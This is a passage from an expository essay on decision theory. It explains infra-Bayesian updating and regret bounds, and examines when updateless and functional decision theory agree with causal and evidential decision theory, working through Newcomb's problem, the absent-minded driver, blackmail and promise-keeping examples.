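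The factor in m records how well each distribution predicted the observation. Suppose that distribution A gave the observation a probability of 0.5 and distribution B gave it 0.01. The agent must choose between two acts, one worth 0.9 under A and 0.5 under B, and the other worth 0.5 under A and 0.9 under B. If the agent conditions A and B separately, it ignores that A gave the observation fifty times the probability that B did, and both acts have a worst case of 0.5.

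Multiplying by the two probabilities keeps this information, but on its own it leads to the wrong choice. The first act becomes worth 0.45 under A and 0.005 under B, and the second 0.25 under A and 0.009 under B. The minimum for both acts comes from B, only because B's values are now tiny, so the agent chooses the act that suits B even though the evidence favours A. Adding b to each value corrects this. If the agent would have received 0.6 had the observation not occurred, b is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for A and 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594 for B. The first act is now worth at least 0.599 and the second at least 0.55, so the agent chooses the act that suits A.

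To be an infradistribution, a set of pairs must also meet several conditions. It must be closed and convex. It must contain every pair that could be added without changing h(f) for any f, so that two different infradistributions always give different values of h(f) for some f. Some of these extra pairs have measures that are negative in places, with a b large enough to compensate, but they never determine the minimum. A utility function that is 0 everywhere must have value 0, and one that is 1 everywhere must have value 1, as with expectations under a probability distribution.

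Infra-Bayesianism recovers maxmin expected utility when each distribution P in a credal set C is paired with the number 0. Then h(f) is exactly the minimum of E_P[f] over C, which is Gilboa and Schmeidler's formula. The extra pairs needed to complete the set don't change this minimum. If C contains only one distribution, h(f) is exactly ordinary expected utility. nLab's *infra-Bayesianism*, an entry in an online mathematics wiki, also describes infradistributions as generalising credal sets, which in turn generalise probability distributions.

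Kosoy and Appel also prove that the function h determines its infradistribution. Any h gives an infradistribution if it is suitably continuous, meets the two conditions on 0 and 1, never falls when f rises, and is concave. Concavity means that the value of a mixture of two bets is at least the average of their values. In Ellsberg's urn B, for example, bets on black and on red are worth 40 each, but an equal mixture of the two pays 50 whatever the colour. Probability distributions are the infradistributions for which h is linear, which means the value of a mixture always equals the average of the bets' values.

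### The update rule

Suppose the agent learns that an event Z has occurred. It now needs to value functions f that are defined only on Z, but h applies only to functions defined on every outcome. Kosoy and Appel fill the gap with a second function g, which gives the utility of each outcome outside Z. Write f ⋆ g for the function that equals f on Z and g elsewhere. The updated value of f is

h(f | Z, g) = [h(f ⋆ g) − h(0 ⋆ g)] / [h(1 ⋆ g) − h(0 ⋆ g)].

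Subtracting h(0 ⋆ g) assigns the value 0 to a utility of 0 on Z, and dividing by the denominator assigns the value 1 to a utility of 1 on Z.

If h is the expectation under a single distribution P, it is linear, and h(f ⋆ g) splits into two sums:

h(f ⋆ g) = Σ P(x)f(x) over x in Z + Σ P(x)g(x) over x outside Z.

The second sum also appears in h(0 ⋆ g) and h(1 ⋆ g), so it cancels in both the numerator and the denominator. This leaves

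h(f | Z, g) = [Σ P(x)f(x) over x in Z] / P(Z),

which is the expectation of f conditional on Z. If f is 1 where a hypothesis is true and 0 where it is false, this is Bayes' rule. Kosoy and Appel describe the calculation as a "sanity check".

In the earlier example, a coin is equally likely to be fair or double-headed, and it lands heads on the first toss. Let f be 1 if the coin is double-headed and 0 if it is fair, and suppose the agent would have received 0.6 if the coin had landed tails. Tails had a probability of 1/4, so h(0 ⋆ g) is 0.15. Then h(f ⋆ g) is 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65 and h(1 ⋆ g) is 0.75 + 0.15 = 0.9. The updated value is (0.65 − 0.15)/(0.9 − 0.15) = 0.5/0.75 = 2/3, as Bayes' rule gives. Replacing 0.6 with any other number gives the same answer.

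Dynamic consistency also follows from the formula. If g gives the utility the agent would get in the other branches, h(f ⋆ g) is the value of the whole plan as the agent saw it at the start. The update subtracts the same number from every plan's value and divides by the same positive number, so it can't change their order. In the coin example, h(0 ⋆ g) is 0.25 and h(1 ⋆ g) is 0.75, so the updated values are (0.5 − 0.25)/0.5 = 0.5 for "tails" and (0.25 − 0.25)/0.5 = 0 for "heads".

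When h isn't linear, the terms in g don't cancel, and the agent's choice can depend on them. Suppose the agent had mistakenly committed to saying "heads" if the coin landed tails. The tails branch would then contribute 0 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. After the coin lands heads, saying "heads" has a worst case of 0.25 and saying "tails" has a worst case of 0, so the agent should say "heads". The best response has changed, even though the observation and initial beliefs are the same as before, because the agent would have acted differently if the coin had landed tails.

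The updated belief may no longer be a credal set. In the original example, the update leaves COPY with a b of 0.5 and REVERSE HEADS with a b of 0. Suppose that instead of naming a side, the agent starts with 0.5 and can bet any part of it at even odds that it is in REVERSE HEADS. Betting x gives a total of 1 − x in COPY and 0.5 + x in REVERSE HEADS. The smaller total is highest when x is 0.25, so the agent does best by betting half of what it has. It bets on REVERSE HEADS because it expects less from the other branch there. Kosoy points out that an agent with a credal set and a utility linear in money can always do best on a single bet by staking either everything or nothing.

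### Updating a mixture of hypotheses

An infra-Bayesian agent usually has many hypotheses, each of them an infradistribution, and a prior that gives hypothesis i the weight w_i. The value of f under the mixture is the weighted average Σ w_i h_i(f). Kosoy and Appel's Theorem 6 describes how to update it. Let

p_i = h_i(1 ⋆ g) − h_i(0 ⋆ g)

be the denominator of the update rule for hypothesis i. Substituting the weighted average into the rule gives a numerator of Σ w_i p_i h_i(f | Z, g) and a denominator of Σ w_i p_i. Updating the whole mixture is therefore the same as updating each hypothesis and changing its weight from w_i to w_i p_i / Σ w_j p_j.

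This is Bayes' rule with p_i in place of the probability of the evidence under hypothesis i. If every hypothesis is a single distribution, the terms in g cancel, p_i equals that probability, and the update gives the ordinary Bayesian posterior. For other hypotheses, p_i measures how much value is at stake in Z, given what the agent would get outside Z.

Suppose hypothesis 1 gives Z a probability of 0.4, and hypothesis 2 is a credal set that includes every probability of Z from 0.2 to 0.6. The two start with equal weight. For hypothesis 1, p is 0.4 whatever g is. If g is 0 everywhere, the worst case under hypothesis 2 is that Z has probability 0.2, so p is 0.2 and the weight of hypothesis 1 rises to 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. If g is 1 everywhere, the worst case is that Z has probability 0.6. Then h(1 ⋆ g) is 1, h(0 ⋆ g) is 0.4 and p is 0.6, so the weight of hypothesis 1 falls to 0.4.

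If p_i is 0, then according to hypothesis i nothing that happens in Z matters, and the hypothesis drops out. Bayesian updating likewise drops a hypothesis that assigned the evidence a probability of 0. The update fails only if every hypothesis drops out.

### What is new, and what it costs

Much of this was known before infra-Bayesianism. Researchers had long studied sets of distributions as imprecise probability, and the mathematician Shige Peng had written a book on nonlinear expectations. Kosoy and Appel say they learned of this work only after reaching similar ideas independently. They say their main innovations are the extra information attached to each distribution, which makes dynamically consistent updating possible, and the treatment of environments in which an agent acts and learns. Kosoy most emphasizes combining imprecise probability with reinforcement learning theory, which studies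 agents that learn from rewards.

The drawback is that updates depend on the agent's utility function. Two Bayesians with the same prior and evidence have the same posterior even if they want different things, but two infra-Bayesians may not, because their different goals give them different functions g. In the example above, changing g alone moved the weight of hypothesis 1 from two thirds to 0.4. An agent also has to work out what it would have received in every branch it did not observe, which may take a lot of computation.

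Setting g to 0 avoids this and keeps the update closest to ordinary probability theory. But the agent then ignores what happens in the other branches, and the coin problem returns. After heads, both answers again have a worst case of 0.

Some readers questioned whether dynamic consistency is worth this drawback. The reader who proposed the 0.1 reward asked why an agent that has seen heads should defer to its earlier self. Kosoy replied that one could ask the same about Bayes' rule, which also ties present beliefs to a past prior. She wants the property because learning theory measures an algorithm's performance from the standpoint of the prior, and an algorithm designed to do well by that standard should keep to it. She also accepts that an agent may have good reason to trust its present reasoning over its past reasoning, for example after running a computation whose result it could not have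 predicted.

Kosoy and Appel now consider their original notation obsolete and recommend an introduction by Brittany Gelb, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*. Gelb works with losses instead of rewards, so the maxmin rule becomes a minimax rule, which minimises the highest expected loss. She calls the case of credal sets "crisp", and a learning agent's hypotheses in that case are crisp causal laws. Beyond the crisp case, her basic objects are contributions and supracontributions.

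### Why assume the worst?

The derivation of Bayes' rule above never uses the minimum, so it gives no reason to prefer worst-case reasoning. Neither does the recovery of expected utility from the urn example. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarised the theory for a newsletter, similarly objected that he saw nothing that forces the choice of the worst case. He thought best-case reasoning could give the same results with adjustments to the rest of the theory. He also doubted that risk aversion was a sufficient justification, because people's risk aversion is quite different from literal worst-case reasoning.

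Kosoy's answer is that the minimum gives a guarantee. If an agent's class of hypotheses is learnable and the true environment satisfies one of them, the agent gets at least the expected utility guaranteed under that hypothesis, in the limit as it gives more and more weight to the distant future. Best-case reasoning gives no comparable guarantee. Suppose the probability of black in urn B is really 0.45 and the agent's hypothesis is the interval from 0.4 to 0.6. The worst-case value of a $100 bet on black is 40, and the agent actually gets 45 on average. The best-case value is 60, which the agent has no assurance of getting. Kosoy also mentions an unpublished theorem that almost any guarantee one might want can be expressed as an infra-Bayesian hypothesis.

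Shah accepted the point about guarantees and agreed with Kosoy about the mathematics, but was confused about what it implied philosophically. He thought a belief should reflect the facts, and the theory seemed to him to choose sets that rationalise an agent's caution. Kosoy replied that using a credal set amounts to the factual claim that the true distribution is in the set. A more general infradistribution gives a lower bound that varies with the true distribution, so one can think of it as a fuzzy version of such a claim. Kosoy's argument is a good reason to use the minimum if one wants guarantees, but it comes from learning theory and not from the agreement with Bayes.

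Kosoy points out that worst-case reasoning need not paralyse an agent that might always be about to die of a stroke, because the agent assumes the worst only within each hypothesis. It still has a prior over hypotheses, one of which may put a low upper bound on the chance of a stroke. Hypotheses on which all acts are equally bad don't affect the choice. Suppose the agent gives 95 percent of its weight to a hypothesis on which two acts are worth 0.7 and 0.4, and 5 percent to one on which anything could happen. The second hypothesis adds 0 to the value of both acts, so they are worth 0.665 and 0.38, and the first is still better. If the agent instead started with a credal set that allowed every possibility, both acts would be worth 0.

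### Which classical learning results come back?

The guarantee in Kosoy's reply is only useful if an agent can learn quickly enough to benefit from it. Appel and Kosoy (2025) study how fast an agent can learn in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. In each of T rounds, the agent chooses an action a, sees an outcome and gets a reward between 0 and 1. A model M assigns to each action a credal set M(a) of distributions over outcomes. Nature may choose any distribution in that set each round, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far.

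Let V be the highest reward per round that the agent could guarantee if it knew M. The agent's regret is T × V minus its expected total reward in the worst environment that fits M. If every M(a) contains a single distribution, only one environment fits M, and this is the classical definition of regret. The framework then reduces to one that Foster, Golowich and Han studied in 2023.

In the more general setting, low regret means that the agent eventually does about as well as the best guarantee from any true model in its class, or better. Appel and Kosoy don't use the usual standard for adversarial environments, which compares the agent with the best single action in hindsight. In some of these environments, regret by that standard must grow exponentially with episode length.

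Several classical bounds reappear in infra-Bayesianism. Appel and Kosoy design an estimator that learns which models are true by working like a prediction market. Each model has a bettor, who reliably profits if the model is true and the market's predictions stray from it. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant. This limits how much any bettor can win, so the predictions can't stray from a true model for long. With N models, the total error stays below ln(2N/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ, however many rounds there are. For a thousand models and a δ of 0.05, the bound is about 10.6. This is close to the classical bound for Bayesian updating. For infinite classes of models, the bound grows with the dimension of the class and the logarithm of the number of rounds, as in the classical theory.

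The regret bound for linear bandits also partly matches the classical one. In these problems, the agent chooses repeatedly among actions whose outcomes depend linearly on unknown parameters. As in the classical theory, regret grows as the square root of T, up to logarithmic factors, and in proportion to the dimension of the class of models. An earlier bound of Kosoy's grew with the square of the dimension. But the new bound still contains quantities with no counterpart in the classical theory, including one that depends on the angle between the credal sets and the edges of the space of probabilities.

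Other classical results don't carry over. In the classical theory, an estimator that predicts accurately can't overestimate rewards by much, but with credal sets it can. Suppose a true model specifies only that an action gives a reward of at least 0.7, the action always gives 0.8, and the estimator always predicts 0.9. The prediction fits the model perfectly, but after a thousand rounds the estimator has overestimated the total reward by 100. If the model had specified a single distribution, it would have had to predict 0.8 to be true, and the estimator would have been inaccurate. Appel and Kosoy deal with this by adding to the market a pessimistic bettor that reliably profits when the market overestimates rewards.

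The lower bounds are weaker too. Foster and his co-authors measure the difficulty of a class of models with the decision-estimation coefficient. Roughly, this is the regret an agent can't avoid against models that its actions fail to distinguish from its current estimate. A number ε sets how close a model must be to count as indistinguishable. Classically, the coefficient gives upper and lower bounds on regret that nearly match. Appel and Kosoy define a version for credal sets, but its bounds are further apart. For example, if the coefficient shrinks like the square root of ε, the upper bound on regret grows as T^(3/4), ignoring the contribution of estimation error, while the lower bound grows only as T^(1/2). The bounds still determine which classes an agent can learn with regret that grows as T raised to a power below 1, provided it can keep its estimation errors low.

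Appel and Kosoy also apply their method to tasks with a finite number of states, divided into episodes, in which nature may choose the transition probabilities from a credal set. Their regret bound grows as the square root of the number of episodes, while the best earlier bound grew as the two-thirds power. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, but they leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve the same rate.

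## When do functional and updateless decision theory agree with causal decision theory?

An infra-Bayesian agent is dynamically consistent because its update rule accounts for what it would have received in branches it did not observe. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, gets the same property by not updating. A UDT agent compares policies, each of which assigns an act to every possible observation. It picks the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior and follows that policy whatever it observes.

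*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a closely related theory, FDT, in which an agent asks which output of its own decision procedure would lead to the best outcome. The agent counts the effects of that output wherever someone runs or predicts the procedure, not only in its own body.

Supporters of both theories care most about problems where CDT agents do badly, such as games against copies of themselves. But both theories should also give the same answer as CDT in everyday decisions, such as whether to take an umbrella.

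### Ordinary problems

We call a decision problem ordinary if the agent's choice affects outcomes only through the act it causes. To make this precise, we represent everything that happens as a finite sequence of events and acts, and let utility depend on the whole sequence. The agent may observe only some of the events. An unobserved first event can determine which of several environments the agent is in, so the definition also covers uncertainty about the environment.

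The problem is ordinary if the probability of each event depends only on earlier events and acts, not on what the agent will do later or would have done had it seen something else. A predictor who fills a box according to the agent's future choice breaks this condition, because the box's contents depend on a later act.

The proof also needs the agent to have perfect recall, meaning that it remembers everything it has observed and done. Let h be what the agent knows at some point where it must choose, and let π be a policy that reaches h with positive probability. The expected utility of π from the prior is a sum over complete sequences. Separate the sequences that pass through h from those that don't:

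V(π) = (contribution of sequences that miss h) + q(h) × V_h(π).

Here q(h) is the probability of reaching h, and V_h(π) is the expected utility of following π from h onwards, using probabilities conditional on h.

Changing the policy at h and at later points that can only follow h doesn't change the contribution of the other sequences, because an agent with perfect recall never confuses a point on one of them with a point after h. The probability q(h) also stays the same, because the events leading up to h don't depend on what the agent would do there. If the change raised V_h by d, it would raise V by q(h) × d. But if π is the best policy from the prior, no change can raise V, so π must also be the best policy from h onwards.

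A CDT agent that updates by Bayes' rule makes the same choice by working backwards. At its last decision, it picks the act with the highest expected utility given what it knows. At the decision before that, it expects to choose well later, so it picks the act that begins the best continuation. The UDT agent's act also begins a best continuation, so the two agents can differ only when several acts are equally good. At points the UDT agent's policy never reaches, any act satisfies its rule, because nothing there contributes to V.

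The UDT agent never applies Bayes' rule, but in effect it acts on Bayesian posteriors, because V_h uses conditional probabilities. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) considers someone whose prior favours avocado sandwiches over hummus, but who tastes both and prefers hummus. He argues that choosing by the prior would mean taking the avocado. The alignment researcher Abram Demski replied that the agent chooses a policy. Suppose the prior probability of preferring avocado is 0.7, and the preferred sandwich has value 1 and the other 0. Under the prior, always taking avocado has expected value 0.7, and always taking hummus has expected value 0.3. Taking whichever tasted better has expected value 1, so the UDT agent does that.

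### The absent-minded driver

In 1997, the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published a problem that shows why the proof needs perfect recall. A driver leaving a bar has to take the second highway exit to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a dangerous area and is worth 0. If he misses both exits, he spends the night in a motel, which is worth 1. The two exits look identical, and when he comes to one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

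A driver who always exits gets 0, and one who never exits gets 1. He can do better by tossing a biased coin at each exit. If he continues with probability c, his expected utility is

4c(1 − c) + c² = 4c − 3c²,

which is highest when c is 2/3 and gives him 4/3. A UDT agent adopts this policy in the bar and keeps to it on the road.

A CDT agent's choice depends on how likely it thinks it is to be at the first exit. Suppose it thinks it is equally likely to be at either exit, and that it will follow the plan at any other exit it meets. Exiting is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2. If it continues past the first exit, it can expect ⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1 = 2 at the second, so continuing is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5. It therefore exits, and since it reasons the same way at the first exit, it ends up with 0.

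A different estimate of the probability that the driver is at the first exit removes the conflict. A driver who follows the plan always reaches the first exit but reaches the second only two thirds of the time, so over many trips three fifths of the exits he meets are first exits. If he assigns probability 3/5 to being at the first exit, exiting and continuing are both worth 1.6. CDT then allows the planned coin toss, but it equally allows exiting for certain.

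The proof fails here because the driver can be in the same state of knowledge twice on one trip. Changing what he does in that state changes the probability that he will be in it again, so q(h) is not fixed.

Better estimates don't always make CDT agree with UDT. Suppose an agent visits two identical rooms and forgets the first before entering the second. In each room it presses a red or a blue button. It gets 1 for pressing red both times, 2 for pressing blue both times and 0 for pressing one of each. A CDT agent that is convinced it presses red in the other room does best to press red in this one, whichever room it thinks it is in. A UDT agent compares the two policies and presses blue. If the CDT agent could remember the first room, it would press blue there, knowing that it would then press blue in the second.

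### The claim for FDT

Yudkowsky and Soares treat CDT, FDT and evidential decision theory (EDT) as versions of one formula. In each, the agent chooses the act a with the highest expected utility, calculated in a hypothetical where it takes a. The theories differ in how they construct that hypothetical. An EDT agent conditions on the act, as it would on any other evidence. CDT and FDT agents use a graph whose arrows show which variables depend on which. A CDT agent sets the variable for its act, Act, to a and recalculates only the variables downstream of it. An FDT agent's graph also has a variable F for the output of its decision function. The agent sets F to a and recalculates everything downstream of F.

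According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the three agree if the act causes every correlation between itself and other variables, leaving aside its correlation with F. In that case, writing U for utility,

E[U | a] = E[U | do(Act = a)] = E[U | do(F = a)].

They assert this in one line, without proof, directly after defining the three rules. Levinstein and Soares (2020) make the same claim in one sentence of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, also without proof.

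If the graph is given, a proof takes only a few steps. Suppose that the only arrow out of F goes to Act. Setting F to a then sets Act to a, and any other variable that changes must lie downstream of Act. The same changes occur when a CDT agent sets Act directly, so the two interventions give the same value. If, in addition, nothing upstream of the act affects utility by another route, then learning that the agent did a gives no information about utility beyond the effects of a, and conditioning on a gives the same value as the interventions.

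The equation leaves out observations, which the two theories treat differently. After observing x, a CDT agent conditions on x. An FDT agent instead sets a different variable, F(x), which stands for the output of its procedure when the input is x. The proof for UDT covers the case with observations. If F(x) affects only the act that follows x, then the FDT agent's value for a is the probability of x times the CDT agent's value for a, plus a constant from the other possible observations, so the two agents rank the acts in the same order. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the agent in their preferred version of FDT chooses among policies, as a UDT agent does.

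### Newcomb's problem with a weakening predictor

Newcomb's problem, the most famous in this area, isn't ordinary, but one can gradually turn it into an ordinary problem. Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing, and can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

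A CDT agent takes both boxes. Its act can't change what is in the opaque box, so whatever the probability that the box is full, taking both is worth $1,000 more. An FDT agent reasons that the prediction depends on its decision procedure. If the predictor is right with probability p, taking one box is worth 1,000,000p. Taking both is worth 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − p). Some values are:

| Predictor's accuracy | Taking one box | Taking both boxes |
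|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |

The FDT agent takes one box only if p is above 0.5005. As p falls to 0.5, its expected values smoothly approach those of a CDT agent that thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty. The values become equal at 0.5, where the prediction is no better than a coin toss, but the agents already make the same choice once p falls to 0.5005, when the predictor is still slightly better than chance.

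If both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, the agent sees their contents before choosing. The predictor now fills the second box if she predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing that box full. A CDT agent that sees the million takes both boxes, and so does an EDT agent, because both already know what the boxes contain. If the predictor is 99 percent accurate, an FDT or UDT agent that sees the million leaves the $1,000. If it also takes both boxes whenever the second is empty, its policy has an expected value of $990,010 before it sees the boxes, compared with $11,000 for always taking both.

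At an accuracy of 0.5, leaving the $1,000 is worth $500,500 and always taking both boxes is worth $501,000, a difference of $500. A CDT agent looking at the full box calculates a difference of $1,000. Multiplying that by the probability of seeing a full box, which is one half, gives the $500. This probability is the factor q(h) from the proof.

How accurate the predictor must be for FDT and CDT to disagree depends heavily on the stakes. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a blackmailer who demands $1,000 and will otherwise cause the agent $1,000,000 of damage. She makes the threat only if she predicts that the agent will pay. An agent that would pay always gets blackmailed and loses $1,000. If she has a 0.0009 probability of wrongly predicting that a refusing agent will pay, refusing costs $900 on average, so an FDT agent refuses even after receiving the threat. If that probability rises above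 0.001, refusing costs more than $1,000 on average, and the FDT agent pays, as a CDT agent would. The two theories therefore disagree here only if the blackmailer almost never makes this mistake, whereas in Newcomb's problem they disagree even when the predictor is barely better than chance.

However, an FDT agent's choice depends on more than the predictor's accuracy. Levinstein and Soares imagine a predictor who looks only at eye colour, in a world where 99 percent of blue-eyed people take both boxes. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this also takes both boxes, because the prediction doesn't depend on the agent's decision procedure. So the p in the calculation has to measure how closely the prediction follows the output of that procedure, rather than the predictor's success rate, which may have another source.

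### What counts as depending on a procedure?

Yudkowsky and Soares use the term "subjunctive dependence" for the relation between a procedure and whatever mirrors it. Their standard example is two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but if both work properly, they must show the same answer. If both happen to be pink, their colours don't depend on each other in this way.

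The relation is clear enough in these cases, but it has no general definition. An FDT agent has to suppose that a fixed mathematical function gives an output other than its actual one, which is logically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that it isn't clear how to define an operation for this. They avoid the problem by assuming that the agent starts with a correct graph, and describe working out that graph from experience as perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

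Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, published his objections in 2018 in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He points out that when mathematicians suppose something false, they accept whatever follows from it, including contradictions. If FDT agents did the same, every outcome would follow from every act they didn't take. He also doubts that an agent's probabilities stay coherent under such a supposition, because the agent presumably stays certain of basic arithmetic, which may entail that the supposition is false. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem of James Joyce's, which derives expected utility from constraints on preference and belief, also covers FDT, but Schwarz replies that the theorem assumes coherent probabilities.

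Schwarz also asks whether an FDT agent that considers giving a different answer to one problem can hold fixed its answers to all others. This matters for ordinary problems, such as deciding whether to take an umbrella. Suppose the agent will later face Newcomb's problem. If supposing that it leaves the umbrella at home also changed what it would do about the boxes, it would have a reason to carry the umbrella that had nothing to do with rain. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this in their examples by giving the procedure a separate variable for each input and changing one at a time. This is a reasonable way to draw the graph, but they assume it rather than derive it from an account of what it means to suppose that the procedure gives a different answer.

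MacAskill argues that without such an account FDT is less a theory than a "promissory note". He also doubts that there is any fact about which procedure a physical object is running. Suppose a foreign calculator puts a minus sign in front of a number exactly when ours doesn't. It runs the same procedure as ours if the sign means the opposite there, but a different one if the sign means the same. On many accounts of computation, a physical process runs many procedures at once. MacAskill suggests that some part of the American economy might then happen to match an FDT agent's procedure. Supposing that the agent chose a different sandwich would then mean supposing a different economy, so choosing a sandwich would no longer be an ordinary problem.

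In 2026, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* repeated the complaint that the theory is too underspecified to give real recommendations.

Defenders answer some of these points better than others. Yudkowsky and Soares note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. FDT agents also need only a small part of this ability, such as working out how a prediction would change if their procedure gave a different output. In the comments on MacAskill's essay, one reader replied that the two calculators are clearly equivalent up to a change of notation, and that the problem at hand determines which interpretation matters. This answers the point about minus signs but not the one about the economy. Demski agreed that a satisfactory account must rule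 out matches like the economy one, and called this one of the main obstacles to finding such an account.

Demski mainly replies that CDT agents also start with a graph that someone has to supply. He isn't sure that causal graphs are easier to learn. A robot that plays repeatedly against an exact simulation of itself might find it easier to conclude that it controls the copy than to discover that the two run on separate computers. Still, he calls the lack of a theory of logically impossible suppositions "a grave difficulty", but he thinks every decision theory will eventually face it.

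The comparison with CDT is partly fair, but there is a standard way to check a causal arrow. One can test whether carrying an umbrella affects the rain by tossing a coin each morning to decide whether to carry it. This experiment can't detect an arrow that starts at the decision procedure, because when an agent follows the coin, its procedure no longer determines its act. FDT's agreement with CDT is therefore a theorem about graphs that someone has already drawn, and nobody has a general method for showing that an everyday problem has a graph of the right kind.

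UDT fares better than FDT here, and Demski recommends it as the more concrete theory. Its agreement with CDT follows from the description of the problem, without supposing anything impossible. But whoever writes that description has to decide whether each event depends on the agent's policy. Newcomb's problem specifies this, but in real life the writer has to judge, which raises much the same question as the one about FDT's graph.

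MacAskill's most vivid objection concerns a problem that is clearly not ordinary. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and taking the right one costs $100. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because she predicted that the agent would take the right box. She errs once in a trillion trillion predictions. According to MacAskill, an FDT agent takes the left box and burns to death. He thinks any decision theory should satisfy his principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, which requires an agent that is certain of its situation and of each act's outcome to choose the act with the highest utility.

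Demski answers that a policy of taking the left box saves $100 in all but one of a trillion trillion cases, and compares the complaint to that of a gambler who loses a bet at excellent odds. Whoever is right about the bomb, the case doesn't count against agreement on ordinary problems. The proof shows that a UDT agent with perfect recall satisfies Guaranteed Payoffs at every point it reaches in an ordinary problem, because once each act has only one possible result, the best continuation is the act with the best result.

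### Voting and keeping promises

Many everyday choices involve other people, who may reason in similar ways to us or guess what we will do. Yudkowsky and Soares mention in passing that FDT agents form successful voting coalitions. Suppose a citizen would gain $10,000 if her candidate won, and voting costs her $10 of time. Each extra vote raises the candidate's chance of winning by 1 in 100,000. Her vote is therefore worth 10 cents to her, so if she follows CDT and cares only about these gains and costs, she stays at home.

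Now suppose that 2,000 other supporters decide by the same procedure. If she follows FDT, she compares a world in which all 2,001 vote with one in which none do. If the effects of the votes roughly add up, voting raises the chance of victory by about 2 percent, which is worth about $200 to her, so she votes. She would vote whenever more than 100 votes depended on her procedure.

Whether voting is an ordinary problem depends on how many people share the voter's procedure, and no one knows how to count them, since other voters have different memories, interests and habits of thought. Levinstein and Soares say that FDT needs a theory of similarity between procedures, but that no full one exists. Demski suggests that dependence may come in degrees. MacAskill gives an example in which a predictor relies on nationality, and Demski replies by imagining that 10 percent of Scots take both boxes because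 of a fairy tale they read as children. If one of them had chosen differently, perhaps the rest of that 10 percent would have too, but not other Scots. By the same reasoning, a citizen with 20,000 like-minded neighbours might control 2,000 votes or only her own, and FDT gives her opposite advice in the two cases.

Promises raise a similar difficulty. In a problem that Derek Parfit devised, a driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers a lift to the city in return for $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the deal but detects lies with 99 percent accuracy. Once in the city, CDT and EDT agents have nothing to gain by paying, so they wouldn't pay. The driver can probably tell this and leaves them behind. UDT and FDT agents pay. If dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000, agents who would pay lose $10,990 on average, and agents who would refuse lose $990,000.

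Few drivers judge intentions that accurately, but the calculation also applies to smaller favours. Suppose a stranger can do the agent a favour worth $100, and the agent can repay him $40 afterwards. The stranger helps only if he thinks the agent intends to repay, and he judges this correctly with probability r. A policy of repaying is worth 60r and a policy of not repaying is worth 100(1 − r), so a UDT agent repays if r is above 0.625. The problem isn't ordinary if the stranger does any better than chance, but when he is right only 60 percent of the time, the UDT agent still keeps its $40, as a CDT agent does.

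In practice, both agents will often repay. Keeping a promise usually earns trust, and a CDT agent counts that effect like any other. Schwarz adds that a CDT agent with suitable concerns acts like an FDT agent in many such cases. It cooperates if it cares about the other player, and it defies blackmailers if it is proud enough. The two agents act differently when nobody will hear what they did and they care only about their own payoffs. These conditions are rarer than encounters with people who can read one's intentions, which happen all the time.

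### Evidential decision theory agrees too

In an ordinary problem with perfect recall, an agent that knows what it has observed and how it responds to observations learns nothing new about the past from its own act. For someone who has read the weather forecast, taking an umbrella is no further evidence of rain. So an EDT agent assigns each act the same value as a CDT agent does. In 2015 Tom Everitt, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter extended both theories to sequences of choices and found two natural versions of EDT, one that conditions on the agent's next act and one that conditions on its whole remaining policy. If neither the act nor the policy provides extra evidence, both versions give the same values as CDT.

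EDT does need this extra condition. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent choosing between $1 and $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes the agent do the opposite of what it otherwise would, and it must then pay $1,000 for a medical check-up. If an EDT agent is nearly certain that it will take the $1, it regards taking the $100 as a sign that a ray has struck, so it takes the $1. CDT and FDT agents take the $100.

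When acts give no evidence about anything except their effects, EDT also agrees with CDT, so FDT's agreement with CDT is no reason to prefer it to EDT. The limiting case of Newcomb's problem doesn't favour FDT either, because an EDT agent that isn't already certain of its choice makes the same expected-utility calculation and switches between one-boxing and two-boxing at the same predictor accuracy, 0.5005.

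EDT disagrees with FDT and CDT in a problem about termites. An agent hears a rumour that its house has termites, which would cost it $1,000,000, and gives the rumour a 50% chance of being true. A perfect predictor who knows the truth sends a letter demanding $1,000 if and only if the house is clean and the agent will pay, or the house is infested and the agent will refuse. On receiving the letter, an EDT agent pays because it takes paying as proof that the house is clean. But a policy of paying loses $500,500 on average, compared with $500,000 for refusing, because paying does nothing about termites. FDT and CDT agents both refuse, even though the problem contains a predictor and so isn't ordinary.

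## Is the old result recovered exactly, in the limit, or only in form?

UDT agrees exactly with CDT on ordinary problems. Many other recoveries are weaker, and how strong a recovery is determines what users of the new formalism can reuse from the old theory.

Let Old(x) be the answer (such as a posterior probability, a choice or a set of equilibria) that the old theory gives to a problem x. Let New be the new formalism, and let e(x) be x written in its terms.

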